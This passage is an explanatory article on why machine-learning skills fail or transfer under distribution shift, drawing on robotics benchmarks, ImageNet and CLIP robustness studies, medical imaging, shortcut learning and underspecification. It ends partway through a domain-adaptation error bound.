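# How machine skills transfer when conditions change

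## What does it mean for a machine's skill to transfer?

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a spam filter, developers collect emails that people have marked as spam or wanted, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers match those labels. The result is a learned skill, a rule that turns an input, such as an email or the view from a robot's camera, into an output, such as a label or a movement. The skill transfers when it still works under conditions unlike those in which the model learned it. Researchers call this change in conditions *distribution shift*. It is common outside the laboratory, where hospitals replace their scanners and spammers change their wording. Psychologists who study transfer in people distinguish near transfer, to a very similar situation, from far transfer, to one that looks little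 like the original.

### What a test score measures

The examples that shape a model are its training data. Developers usually hold back some examples as test data and score the model on those, because it could do well on its training examples just by storing them. The test emails are new to the filter, but they come from the same mailboxes and months as the training emails.

That sameness gives the score its meaning. Write x for an input, y for its right answer, and P(x, y) for the probability of meeting that pair in the training data. The usual assumption is that every example, past or future, is an independent draw from P. If f is the model and L(f(x), y) is the penalty for its answer, then the average penalty over n test examples,

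(1/n) · [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

approaches the model's true expected penalty as n grows. But "true" here means true under P. Suppose the filter goes to work where emails and answers follow a different distribution, Q. No term in the sum comes from Q, so a larger test set only gives a more exact answer about P. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, make the same point about training: choosing the model with the lowest average error on the examples is a sound way to get the lowest real error only while the two distributions match. Data from P are *in-distribution*; data from Q are *out-of-distribution*.

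The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that wanted to build a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from sick patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took blood from university students instead. A model could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly, even on held-out samples, from differences in age, hormone levels, diet or drinking. Those differences would not have helped a doctor tell a sick seventy-year-old man from a healthy one.

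### Three ways the data can change

The joint distribution of input x and answer y factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x) = P(y)P(x|y), where P(y|x) is the probability of y given x. The standard types of distribution shift differ in which factor changes.

In *covariate shift*, the inputs change in frequency or appearance between training (P) and use (Q), but the right answer for each input stays the same, so P(x) ≠ Q(x) and P(y|x) = Q(y|x). The book *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a spam filter whose users receive much longer emails, from senders in another time zone, although the same features still indicate spam. If such emails were rare in the training data, developers can weight each training example by Q(x)/P(x). When long emails make up 5% of the training mail and 50% of the users' mail, each long one counts ten times. If the training data had no long emails, the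 weight would be infinite and there would be no examples to apply it to.

*From Manual Observation to Automated Monitoring* (2026), a study of play among dairy calves, reports an example of this shift on working farms. Its detector, trained on eye-level photographs, had detection rates of 75% to 100% with cameras at the side of the pen, but only 25% with cameras overhead. The camera angle changes how a calf looks but not whether it is a calf, so only P(x) had changed. The comparison is rough because the overhead cameras were all on one farm, which may have differed in other ways.

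In *label shift*, the frequency of the answers changes, but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same: P(y) ≠ Q(y) and P(x|y) = Q(x|y). Suppose a filter flags 95% of spam and mistakenly flags 2% of wanted mail. If half of the training mail was spam, about 98% of the emails it flagged were spam. At a company where only 5% of the mail is spam, that figure falls to 71%, even though the filter still flags the same share of each kind of email. The textbook chapter gives a remedy that needs no newly labeled emails. Developers can work out the new spam share from how much mail the filter flags, then correct for it. Here the filter will flag 6.65% of the mail, and given the known rates of 95% and 2%, only a spam share of 5% produces that number.

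In *concept shift*, the right answer for the same input changes, so P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x). The same shop newsletter can be wanted mail to a customer who has just signed up and spam to that customer a year later. Tamang and colleagues also include cases where a category absent from training appears, as when a model that knows only dogs and cats receives a picture of a fox. Concept shift is the hardest of the three to repair because the old labels are now wrong. If the change is gradual, a little more training on fresh examples may be enough. After an abrupt change, developers may have to collect new labels and start again.

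Robust learning is impossible without some assumption about how the new distribution Q relates to the training distribution P. Suppose everyone began calling cats "dogs" and dogs "cats" while the pictures stayed the same. P(x) would still equal Q(x), but every correct answer would have flipped, and no number of unlabeled pictures would reveal the change. Anyone who expects a skill to transfer therefore assumes that some parts of the world will stay the same.

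### When the change comes, and what causes it

A spam filter classifies each email in one step, but a robot's task takes longer, and the world can change before the robot finishes. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a set of simulated tabletop tasks for robot arms, therefore separates *static shifts*, which the testers set before the robot moves and then leave fixed, from *runtime shifts*, which happen during the task.

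Similar changes can have very different effects depending on whether they come before the task starts or midway through it. LingBot-VA, one of the control systems in the test, succeeded 56.7% of the time when an object's destination was changed before the start, but only 29.2% when it was changed midway. With camera changes, success was higher when the change came midway (60.8%) than when it was there from the start (6.3%). *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark for mid-task changes, offers reasons for both results. A midway change can be harder because the robot has to continue from wherever its earlier actions left it, and may still be carrying out moves it chose before the change. It can also be easier, because the robot may be nearly finished.

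Most shifts have outside causes, such as the seasons or new users, but others come from the system's own use. When a spam filter blocks certain wording, spammers stop using it, and the filter's training data goes out of date. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gave such cases a common mathematical form. Ordinary theory assumes that the data distribution is fixed, but the paper treats it as a function D(θ) of the model in use, where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in a survey, a prediction can help make itself either true or false. A site that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely, whereas a traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it, so the road fills up.

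The usual response is to retrain repeatedly on fresh data. If the error function is suitably well behaved and changes in the model have only a weak effect on the data, this process converges to a model that is the best choice for the data its own use produces. A different model might still have led to different data and fewer errors.

### Perceiving, interpreting and acting

A shift can affect a system at any of three stages of its work. Perceiving turns sensor readings into a description of what is there. Interpreting determines what that description means for the task and what to do. Acting carries out the decision. An image classifier only perceives, a language model answering a question mostly interprets, and a household robot does all three.

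*CuriousBot* (Wang, Fermoselle and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot of this sort, a four-legged machine with an arm that searches a room for hidden objects. Software that detects objects and tracks the camera's position builds a graph of the objects in the room, where they are, and which of them hide unexplored space. A language model receives the graph as text and picks a skill and a target, such as opening a particular cabinet. A hand-written routine then moves the arm.

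An error at the first stage can affect the later ones. If the position estimate drifts or the detector mislabels an object, the language model may reason well from the faulty graph but still produce a senseless plan, or the arm may reach for the wrong spot. Even with a correct graph, the language model can choose the wrong skill for an object, and the arm will then carry out the mistake. If the graph and plan are both correct, the gripper can still hold too loosely or let go too early. The graph can also become outdated as the arm moves things, because the system does not rebuild its three-dimensional map after every action. An object that the arm knocked aside would keep its old place in the graph. The robot completed 82% of its 50 runs, ten at each of five tasks.

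When a robot's control system is split into separate stages, it is possible to find which one failed. Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TiPToP*, ran 173 trials with a robot arm controlled by distinct modules and traced all 55 failures to their causes. Bad grasps caused 31 and wrong estimates of an object's shape caused 13. The model that names the objects and reads the instruction accounted for six, and the planner for five.

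Many current robots have no such joints to inspect. A *policy* is the rule that turns what a system observes into its next action. In a *vision-language-action model*, the policy is a single trained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), experts watched videos of such robots to learn why they failed at household tasks, and sorted the errors into ten categories, including confused objects, failed grasps and steps in the wrong order.

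Testers can still control which stage a change affects. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) distinguishes between visual changes (which alter the camera images), semantic changes (which alter the instruction) and behavioural changes (which alter the movements an expert would make). *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing policies, adds changes that occur between the stages, such as a motor that distorts its commands or a delay between sensing and moving.

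### Foundation models, zero-shot use and fine-tuning

Developers often start from a *foundation model*, a large model already trained on broad data, instead of training a new model for each task. In *zero-shot* use, they give it the task with no training examples of that task or setting. In *fine-tuning*, they train it further on a smaller dataset for the task. *Transfer learning* is the general name for reusing what a model learned on one task to do better on another. Tamang and colleagues use the term more narrowly. They call a method transfer learning if developers have labelled examples from the new conditions, domain adaptation if the examples are unlabelled, and domain generalisation if there are none.

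Foundation models make shift harder to identify, because an outsider often cannot tell whether a task is new to the model when the training data are broad enough.

Shen and colleagues compared zero-shot use with fine-tuning. Their zero-shot system controlled a robot arm using foundation models, with no robot training data, and a conventional planner. They tested it against π0.5-DROID, a vision-language-action model fine-tuned on 350 hours of robot demonstrations. Over 28 scenes, 15 of them handled by an outside team, the zero-shot system succeeded in 98 of 165 trials and π0.5-DROID in 55, although π0.5-DROID did better on the simplest scenes, with 27 successes out of 40 to the zero-shot system's 22. On a separate simulated benchmark, the zero-shot system scored 46.1%, higher than every other entry that had not trained on data from the benchmark's own simulators. The best entry that had trained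 on such data scored 60.1%. The two systems differ in design as well as training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, but it does show how much a score depends on whether the training data resembled the test.

### How researchers measure transfer

The basic measurement of transfer is a pair of scores, one under familiar conditions and one after the shift, with the drop between them in percentage points. A single score can mislead because the policy that does better under familiar conditions may do worse after the shift. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of ordinary runs and π0.5 in 93.3%. Under runtime shifts, OpenVLA-OFT fell 32.5 points to 64.6%, while π0.5 fell 19.5 points to 73.8%.

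The drop can also mislead when reported alone. OpenVLA, an older policy, lost 28.2 points, fewer than OpenVLA-OFT, but it started from 64.6%, so it lost 44% of its successes while OpenVLA-OFT lost 33%. Another measure for comparing models is *effective robustness*, the accuracy under shift beyond what a model's ordinary test accuracy would predict.

A fair comparison also requires that nothing else changes. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran each simulated household task in matched pairs, with the same objects, starting positions and random seed, so that only the shift differed. Blurring the camera images lowered the success rate from 73.8% to 55.0%, then to 22.5% and finally to zero as the blur grew stronger. At the strongest setting, every run that failed because of the blur did so before completing the first step of the task.

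Turning the camera slightly did not change the overall success rate, but comparing the runs in pairs showed that eight of the 80 changed outcome, four from success to failure and four from failure to success. These results cover one policy on four tasks, which the team chose because the policy could already do them.

The last measure is how much extra data a system needs to recover. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* fine-tuned π0.5 on ten recorded runs for each of eight tasks, then tested it on other tasks. The recorded runs all had shifts of the same kinds as the tests. Average success under those shifts rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from one kind of shift, an obstacle in the arm's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With a changed camera position, success rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%.

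## How well do vision systems see when images differ from their training data?

Much of the research on distribution shift in vision has centered on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs that people sorted into categories such as "payphone" and "rocking chair". Its standard version has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, and during the 2010s it was the main benchmark for image classifiers. By the end of that decade, researchers wanted to know whether classifiers' high scores would hold for other pictures of the same things.

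Some teams collected new test images. ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's collection process with new photographs. ObjectNet shows objects against random backgrounds and from unusual angles. ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white drawings, and ImageNet-R of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one standard network, ResNet-50, got wrong. Other teams altered existing test images by adding noise, blur, artificial fog or tiny changes calculated to cause errors.

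In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) brought these tests together, running 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions for about a billion predictions. They call a shift natural if the images are unmodified and synthetic if someone altered them to test the model. Every ordinary model they plotted was less accurate even on ImageNetV2, the closest copy of the original test. People do about equally well on both sets, so the new photographs are not simply harder to recognize.

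### Effective robustness

As with the robot policies, neither the score after the shift nor the drop is enough for a fair comparison. Suppose model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B does slightly better on the shifted images, but its score falls by 14 points, compared with five for A. The usual drop also depends on a model's score on the standard test.

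Taori and colleagues therefore worked out what a model's ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. They took 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness, plotted standard accuracy against shifted accuracy, and fitted a trend. (The trend is a straight line once each accuracy p is rescaled to log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.) If acc₁ is a model's standard accuracy, acc₂ its shifted accuracy and β the trend, then the effective robustness of model f is

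ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Suppose the trend predicts that a model scoring 80% on the standard test will score 68% on the shifted one, and that a model scoring 90% will score 80%. Model A then has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = 7 points, and model B has 76 − 80 = −4. One real model in the study, EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, learned from ImageNet and a Google collection of 300 million images. The trend predicted that it would lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2. It lost 7.5, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points.

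A method can produce positive effective robustness and still not be worth using. Some of the models had adversarial training, which means learning from images altered to fool them. On a test that counts a model's worst result among several neighboring video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the training also made them less accurate overall, and the ResNet-50 versions scored 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than the same network without it. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy on shifted images relative robustness, and argue that a useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

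The study included 86 models built with some robustness method, and most of those methods gave little or no help on natural shifts. How well a model handled altered images was a poor predictor of how well it handled new ones. The correlation between effective robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, and for adversarial changes it was about zero. Robustness methods helped more on ImageNet-R, where training with one combination of artificial image changes raised effective robustness by 11.2 points.

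Training on larger and more varied data was the main thing that helped across several natural shifts, but it didn't help reliably. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, meaning it was slightly less accurate on shifted images than its standard test accuracy predicted. Quantity alone didn't seem to improve robustness either. When researchers cut ImageNet's training set to as little as one thirty-second of its size, accuracy fell on both the standard and shifted tests, but the relationship between the two scores stayed the same.

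### What CLIP changed

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a foundation model trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training makes the two lists similar when the image and text belong together and different when they do not. To classify a photograph, a user writes a description for each category, such as "a photo of a payphone", and CLIP picks the one whose numbers best match the image's. CLIP can therefore attempt ImageNet zero-shot, meaning without training on ImageNet's labelled examples.

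CLIP's gain in robustness was far larger than any in the 2020 study. Most ImageNet models lost about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP lost about six, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). Because CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, Fang and colleagues tried to separate five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of text in training, the use of text descriptions at test time, and the training objective of matching images with text.

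To test the effect of text, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with category labels. When test images differed from the training data, the two models followed roughly the same trend, and neither came close to CLIP.

They also ran the reverse experiment. CLIP training on a set of 15 million Flickr images does produce robustness, so they kept those images and removed nearly all of the language. Their network first learned from the images alone, then learned categories from about 11% of them, which the team had labeled by searching the captions for category names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training on the full set. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

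The wording of the test descriptions did not explain CLIP's robustness in tests of more than a hundred combinations, and other models that learned by matching pairs on ImageNet showed little or no robustness. The earlier experiments with smaller training sets had already suggested that size was not the cause, which left the make-up of the data as the explanation. Captions helped only indirectly, by letting developers use a much wider range of pictures without paying people to label them.

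### Robust, or already familiar?

This result has two possible explanations. Varied photographs might teach a model more general features, which it can then apply to kinds of drawings it has never seen. Or the web data might already contain many drawings, in which case the drawing tests are not out-of-distribution for CLIP.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They hand-labeled 19,000 images from a web collection of about 200 million as natural, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of these to train a program that extracted 57 million natural images from the collection. They compared CLIP trained only on natural images with CLIP trained on random samples of the whole collection, at least 7.9% of which was renditions.

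The two versions did about equally well on photographs, but on most of the rendition tests, the version trained only on natural images was about 0.4 times as accurate as the other. When each version had 57 million training images and the test sets were cleaned of images that did not belong, the natural-image version averaged 17.8% on renditions and the other averaged 39.6%. The ratio stayed much the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests that more photographs alone would not close the gap.

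The sorting program was strict and also threw out many ambiguous pictures, but their loss is unlikely to explain the natural-only model's lower accuracy on renditions. When the team replaced 13 million of the 57 million natural images with clear renditions, still leaving out the ambiguous pictures, average accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8%.

The 2022 conclusion that data matter most still holds, but much of CLIP's apparent transfer to drawings came from training on drawings. However, models that started with more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given score on rendition tests, so some of what they learned from photographs did transfer to drawings.

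A model's effective robustness also depends on the pair of datasets used to measure it, and can change when either the baseline or the comparison dataset does. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) reports an analysis by Shi and colleagues that used the Flickr images together with ImageNet, instead of ImageNet alone, as the baseline. Against this baseline, none of the models, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others.

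Outsiders often cannot inspect a model's training data, so Crabbé and colleagues looked for signs of robustness inside the networks. Many robust CLIP models had a few internal features with values far above the average, often by several orders of magnitude, while the models with no effective robustness had no such features. These features are an imperfect sign of robustness, because CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet lost them, yet most kept some of their robustness.

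### Why mild changes can do the most damage

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and answer in text. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, March 2026) tested how 11 such models, all with downloadable weights, cope with altered images. It used 42 kinds of alteration at three strengths each, plus seven that are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down, for a total of 133 altered settings. The questions were 869 from MMBench, which mostly tests what a model can see, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which leans more on subject knowledge and reasoning. The main averages cover nine of the models, and the two that reason at length before answering have separate results.

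How far scores fell had little to do with how bad a picture looked. Glass blur, which distorts an image locally, lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 points at its mildest setting. Heavy JPEG compression lowered scores by only 0.3 points for the Qwen models and 0.6 for the InternVL models. The largest drops, between 26 and 34 points depending on the model, came from enlarging the image sixfold, with the computer filling in the new pixels. Strong elastic warping, which bends the image as if it were printed on rubber, lowered scores by 23 to 29 points.

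Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause is how these models process images. Most split the picture into small patches and turn each into numbers. Compression and noise leave the layout within and between patches mostly intact, but warping, blurring through glass and resizing disturb it. A person judges the picture as a whole and may barely notice a disturbance at that scale. This is plausible, but the team did not test it by changing the patches. It also does not explain why glass blur did less harm as it grew stronger. The Qwen models lost 7.0 points at the mildest setting, then 5.6 and 4.1 at stronger ones.

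Such reversals were common. On MMBench, 30% of the combinations of model and alteration had at least one step at which a stronger setting did less harm than a weaker one. On MMMU-Pro it was 56%, but that figure needs some care because a difference of one question out of 532, or about 0.2 points, was enough to count as a reversal.

Smaller losses on MMMU-Pro do not show that the models saw better there, because a model that can answer many questions from the text alone has less accuracy to lose when the image gets worse. When the team removed the images, accuracy fell by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. On MMBench, the strongest enlargement eliminated 65.6% of the benefit of having an image.

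Turning the images upside down lowered scores on MMBench by 10.3 points, mirroring them by 6.9, and inverting their colors by 10.1. These losses probably overstate the weakness, because the benchmark kept the original answers. Mirroring a picture changes the right answer to a question about which object is on the left, and inverting its colors changes the answer to a question about color. For those questions the alteration is a concept shift, and a model that described the new picture correctly would be marked wrong.

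Reasoning before answering did not make up for damaged input. On MMBench, the strongest enlargement lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 30.2 points and the score of its reasoning version by 30.8. Model size did not reliably predict robustness either. The 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter Qwen models each suffered serious losses in 3.8% of settings, compared with 9.8% for a 4-billion-parameter InternVL model.

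### When ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

An ImageNet model's standard accuracy predicts its accuracy on ImageNetV2 very well. The trend that Taori and colleagues fitted accounted for nearly all of the variation between ordinary models on ImageNetV2, and for 95% of it on ObjectNet. The models had all learned from the same images, and the new tests used the same categories with new photographs. Under these conditions, the model with the higher standard accuracy is very likely to be more accurate after the shift too, even though both models will lose accuracy. On a set of YouTube frames whose categories matched ImageNet's less well, the trend accounted for 83% of the variation.

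The link between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted images weakens when models have learned from different data. CLIP does much better on shifted images than the ImageNet trend would predict from its ordinary accuracy. Further training can also raise ordinary accuracy without raising accuracy on shifted images. Fitting a classifier to CLIP's features with ImageNet's training images raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but its average accuracy across seven natural shifts fell slightly. Accuracy rose clearly only on ImageNetV2, the near-copy of ImageNet, and it fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R.

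ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, so models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Later models therefore caught up quickly on ImageNet-A, while progress on the ordinary re-collected test sets was slow. A very low score on a filtered test may reflect how the pictures were chosen more than how hard they are.

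Models that score the same on clean images can score differently on altered ones. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B both scored 88.4% on unaltered MMBench images. At the strongest enlargement, Qwen's score fell by 26.3 points and Molmo's by 33.9.

Even a ranking of classifiers made under shift may not hold for a stronger version of the same shift. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add gradual changes in weather and style, such as snow that builds from a light fall until it covers the object. It tested more than 40 classifiers under 14 such shifts at five strengths, and their order changed with both the kind of shift and its strength. The benchmark also records the point at which a classifier first gets an image wrong. A developer of driverless cars could use this to learn how much snow makes a classifier fail, which an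 average over all conditions would not show. However, the images are artificial, and the generator sometimes distorts an object until it no longer belongs to its category. An automatic filter caught 88% of those failures but also discarded 12% of the good images.

### What the leading systems can see

The most capable systems of 2026 can each do many visual tasks that once required separate models. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, September 2026) used tests from 55 benchmarks to evaluate six of them: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra, Muse Spark 1.3, Fable 5, Qwen 3.8-Max and Kimi K3. It compared their scores with those of people, and of specialist or earlier general models, where such figures existed. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the six on every task in the table below. The tasks use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row.

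| Task | Best of the six systems | Reference model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | – | 98.0 |
| Understanding documents and charts | 92.8 | – | 89.3 |
| Detecting objects | 89.1 | 78.4 | – |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 61.1 | 98.9 |
| Locating findings in chest X-rays | 61.5 | 81.8 | – |
| Locating objects in satellite and aerial images | 26.4 | 75.5 | – |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 57.1 | 82.0 |

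The systems read at or above the human level, and all six beat the human figure for documents and charts. Fewer do well at object detection. Qwen 3.8-Max also passed the specialist, with 87.0, but Fable 5 scored 31.1. All six fell short on the tasks at the bottom of the table, with scores from 14.1 to 23.8 on pathology images.

Knowing about a field did not ensure that a model could see well in it. GPT-6 Astra scored 86.0 on questions about medical images, above the best earlier model's 81.5. But in the pathology examples that Rasheed and colleagues examined, it outlined cell nuclei accurately and struggled to tell one type from another. On satellite images, the best system scored 50.0 on questions that require reasoning, ahead of an earlier general model's 43.9, but no system came near the specialist at marking where small objects were.

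These figures measure breadth of skill but don't isolate the effect of changed conditions, because no system took the same test under both familiar and changed conditions. Nobody outside the companies knows how many pathology slides or satellite images each system trained on. A system could score low because such images were rare in its training, because the task demands very fine distinctions, or because it cannot express an exact outline in the form the benchmark requires. The specialists' scores show that much better results are possible from the same images. Handing part of the job to a specialist can help, as it did with satellite images, where dedicated models for locating objects substantially improved the results.

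### Medical images from a new hospital

A medical system may have to work with images from a hospital that supplied none of its training data, where the scanners, the patients and the reasons for taking an image can all differ. Taori and colleagues used medical diagnosis as their main example of why robustness matters. They cited the difficulty of moving a system that detects diabetes from retinal images out of the laboratory. They also cited 2018 work on chest X-rays, which found classifiers brittle even when there was no recognized confounder (a background factor linked to both the image and the diagnosis).

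When medical images have a confounder, it is often the hospital they came from. Neural networks can learn to tell which dataset an image came from, and that origin can help predict the diagnosis. Suppose a model trains on X-rays from two hospitals. Hospital A sends only its sickest patients for imaging, and 40% of its X-rays show pneumonia. At hospital B, 5% do. A model that recognizes hospital A's images from some mark of its scanners can rate pneumonia eight times as likely in them as in hospital B's, without using any evidence from the lungs. That cue is a shortcut, because it predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. If hospital A begins to X-ray every patient it admits and its rate falls to 5%, the model will keep overestimating the chance of pneumonia there.

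Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, call this a provenance shift and give it a precise form. Let Y be the diagnosis, Z the hospital, and X′ the parts of the input that have no bearing on the diagnosis. What the model can infer from those parts is

P(Y | X′) = Σ P(Y | Z) · P(Z | X′),

where the sum runs over the hospitals. P(Z | X′) is the model's ability to recognize the hospital, which may carry over perfectly well. The failure comes from P(Y | Z), the rate of disease it has learned to attach to each one. The overall rate need not change at all. If pneumonia became rarer in hospital A's images and equally more common in hospital B's, with the same number of images from each, a check on the total number of cases would find nothing wrong.

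Pooling data from more hospitals can therefore make a model worse if disease rates differ between them. A simple precaution is to choose training examples so that the rate is the same at every site, so knowing where an image came from doesn't help the model predict disease. Tan and colleagues compared 19 training methods and found that removing the link between source and label in this way remained a strong option. Their experiments used text, including clinical notes, so they support the reasoning but do not measure how much balancing the rates would help with scans. Balancing also would not help when a new scanner makes the same lung look different.

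Held-out images from the original hospitals cannot reveal either problem. Developers need to test on later images from the same hospitals, to catch changes over time, and on images from hospitals that supplied no training data. Medical researchers call the second kind of test external validation.

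## Why does a skill learned on one set of data fail on another?

Suppose a classifier can use two cues to tell cows from camels in photographs. One is the background, because most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand. The other is the animal's shape, which the classifier sometimes misreads. In the training data, the background indicates the right animal 95% of the time and the shape 90%. Cows and camels are equally common, and for a given animal the two cues err independently. The classifier is then used in a region where cows graze along a beach and camels live on green farms. There the background is right only 20% of the time, while the shape is still right 90% of the time.

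Multiplying the probabilities gives the share of photographs of each kind.

| Background | Shape | Training data | New region |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85.5% | 18% |
| right | wrong | 9.5% | 2% |
| wrong | right | 4.5% | 72% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.5% | 8% |

Shape and background conflict in 14% of the training photographs, and the background is right in 68% of those (9.5 out of 14). The most accurate classifier on these photographs therefore always gives the answer that matches the background, and it scores 95%. In the new region the same rule scores 20%, much worse than a coin toss. A classifier that uses only shape scores 90% in both places, but it looks five points worse when tested on held-out training photographs.

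Neither a bug nor a shortage of data causes this failure. Training the model on a million more photographs from the same places would make it rely even more on the background.

### Shortcuts

The background in this example is a shortcut, like the scanner marks in the pneumonia example. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a network might learn by the tests they pass. Some rules fit the training examples but fail on held-out ones, which is ordinary overfitting. Others also pass the held-out test but fail when conditions change, because they rely on shortcuts. Only the rule the developers intended passes all three tests.

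In one demonstration, a small network learned to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by position. Counting white pixels would also have distinguished the shapes, since the moons were smaller.

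The images fit all of these rules equally well, so the network's *inductive bias* determined which one it learned. This bias is the set of assumptions built into the network by its structure, training data, error measure and training procedure. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have used position in this way. The usual error measure for classifiers also encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple cue that works.

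Geirhos and colleagues take the real case of cows on beaches from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), a study of camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. Each camera takes every picture against the same scenery, so the background is an obvious shortcut for a classifier. One system had already reached 94.9% accuracy on photographs from the Serengeti, but none of the earlier studies that the paper reviews had tested a classifier at a location missing from its training data. Researchers still test classifiers on the paper's own photographs, which come from the American Southwest. *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with the Serengeti photographs to study recognition across continents.

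Models also learn shortcuts outside vision. The language model BERT did better than chance at picking the correct line of argument in one dataset by detecting the word "not". Amazon built a hiring tool that learned from past decisions to prefer men, and removing applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. Animals do something similar. Geirhos and colleagues relate an anecdote in which rats, which see color poorly, seemed to find their way through a maze by the color of its walls but were using the smell of the paint.

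### When several models tie

In the cow example, the wrong rule scores higher on the ordinary test. If the shape rule were also right 95% of the time, the two would tie, and a detail such as the random numbers at the start of training might decide which one the developers get. In the new region, the shape rule would score 95% and the other 20%.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They separate this problem from structural failures, in which the training data favor the wrong rule. Repeating the training can distinguish the two, because a structural failure should appear in every run, while an underspecified procedure gives models that fail in different ways.

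A standard model of an epidemic illustrates the problem. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is how long they stay infectious. We can estimate this growth rate from early case counts, but not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days, and also if β = 0.7 per day and D = 2 days, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first version and about 5% in the second.

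D'Amour and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 image classifier on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. The 50 models scored an average of 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A model's standard score did not reliably predict its score on the altered images.

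This is consistent with the close link that Taori and colleagues found between standard and shifted accuracy. Their models covered a wide range of standard scores, whereas these 50 were practically tied, so their standard scores varied too little to show a trend. Random seeds also mattered much more for some shifts than for others. On ObjectNet's unaltered photographs, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points.

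The team found a similar result with a system for detecting eye disease. They fine-tuned it ten times and tested the copies on retinal photographs from a type of camera not used in training. The copies differed more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of them had nearly identical calibration (how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) on every familiar camera but differed clearly on the new one.

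Underspecification is the easier of the two problems to fix. Developers can choose the better of two tied models without losing ordinary accuracy, provided they have some test outside the training conditions to compare them on. In the structural case, they have to accept a lower score on the usual test, 90% instead of 95%, to get a model that works better in conditions they may not have seen yet.

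### What a guarantee would need

How badly can a classifier do in a new place? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit. Their setting has a source domain S, which supplies labeled training data, and a target domain T, where the classifier h will work. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, the bound is

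ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_T(h) is the classifier's error rate in the target domain and ε_S(h) its error rate in the source domain.

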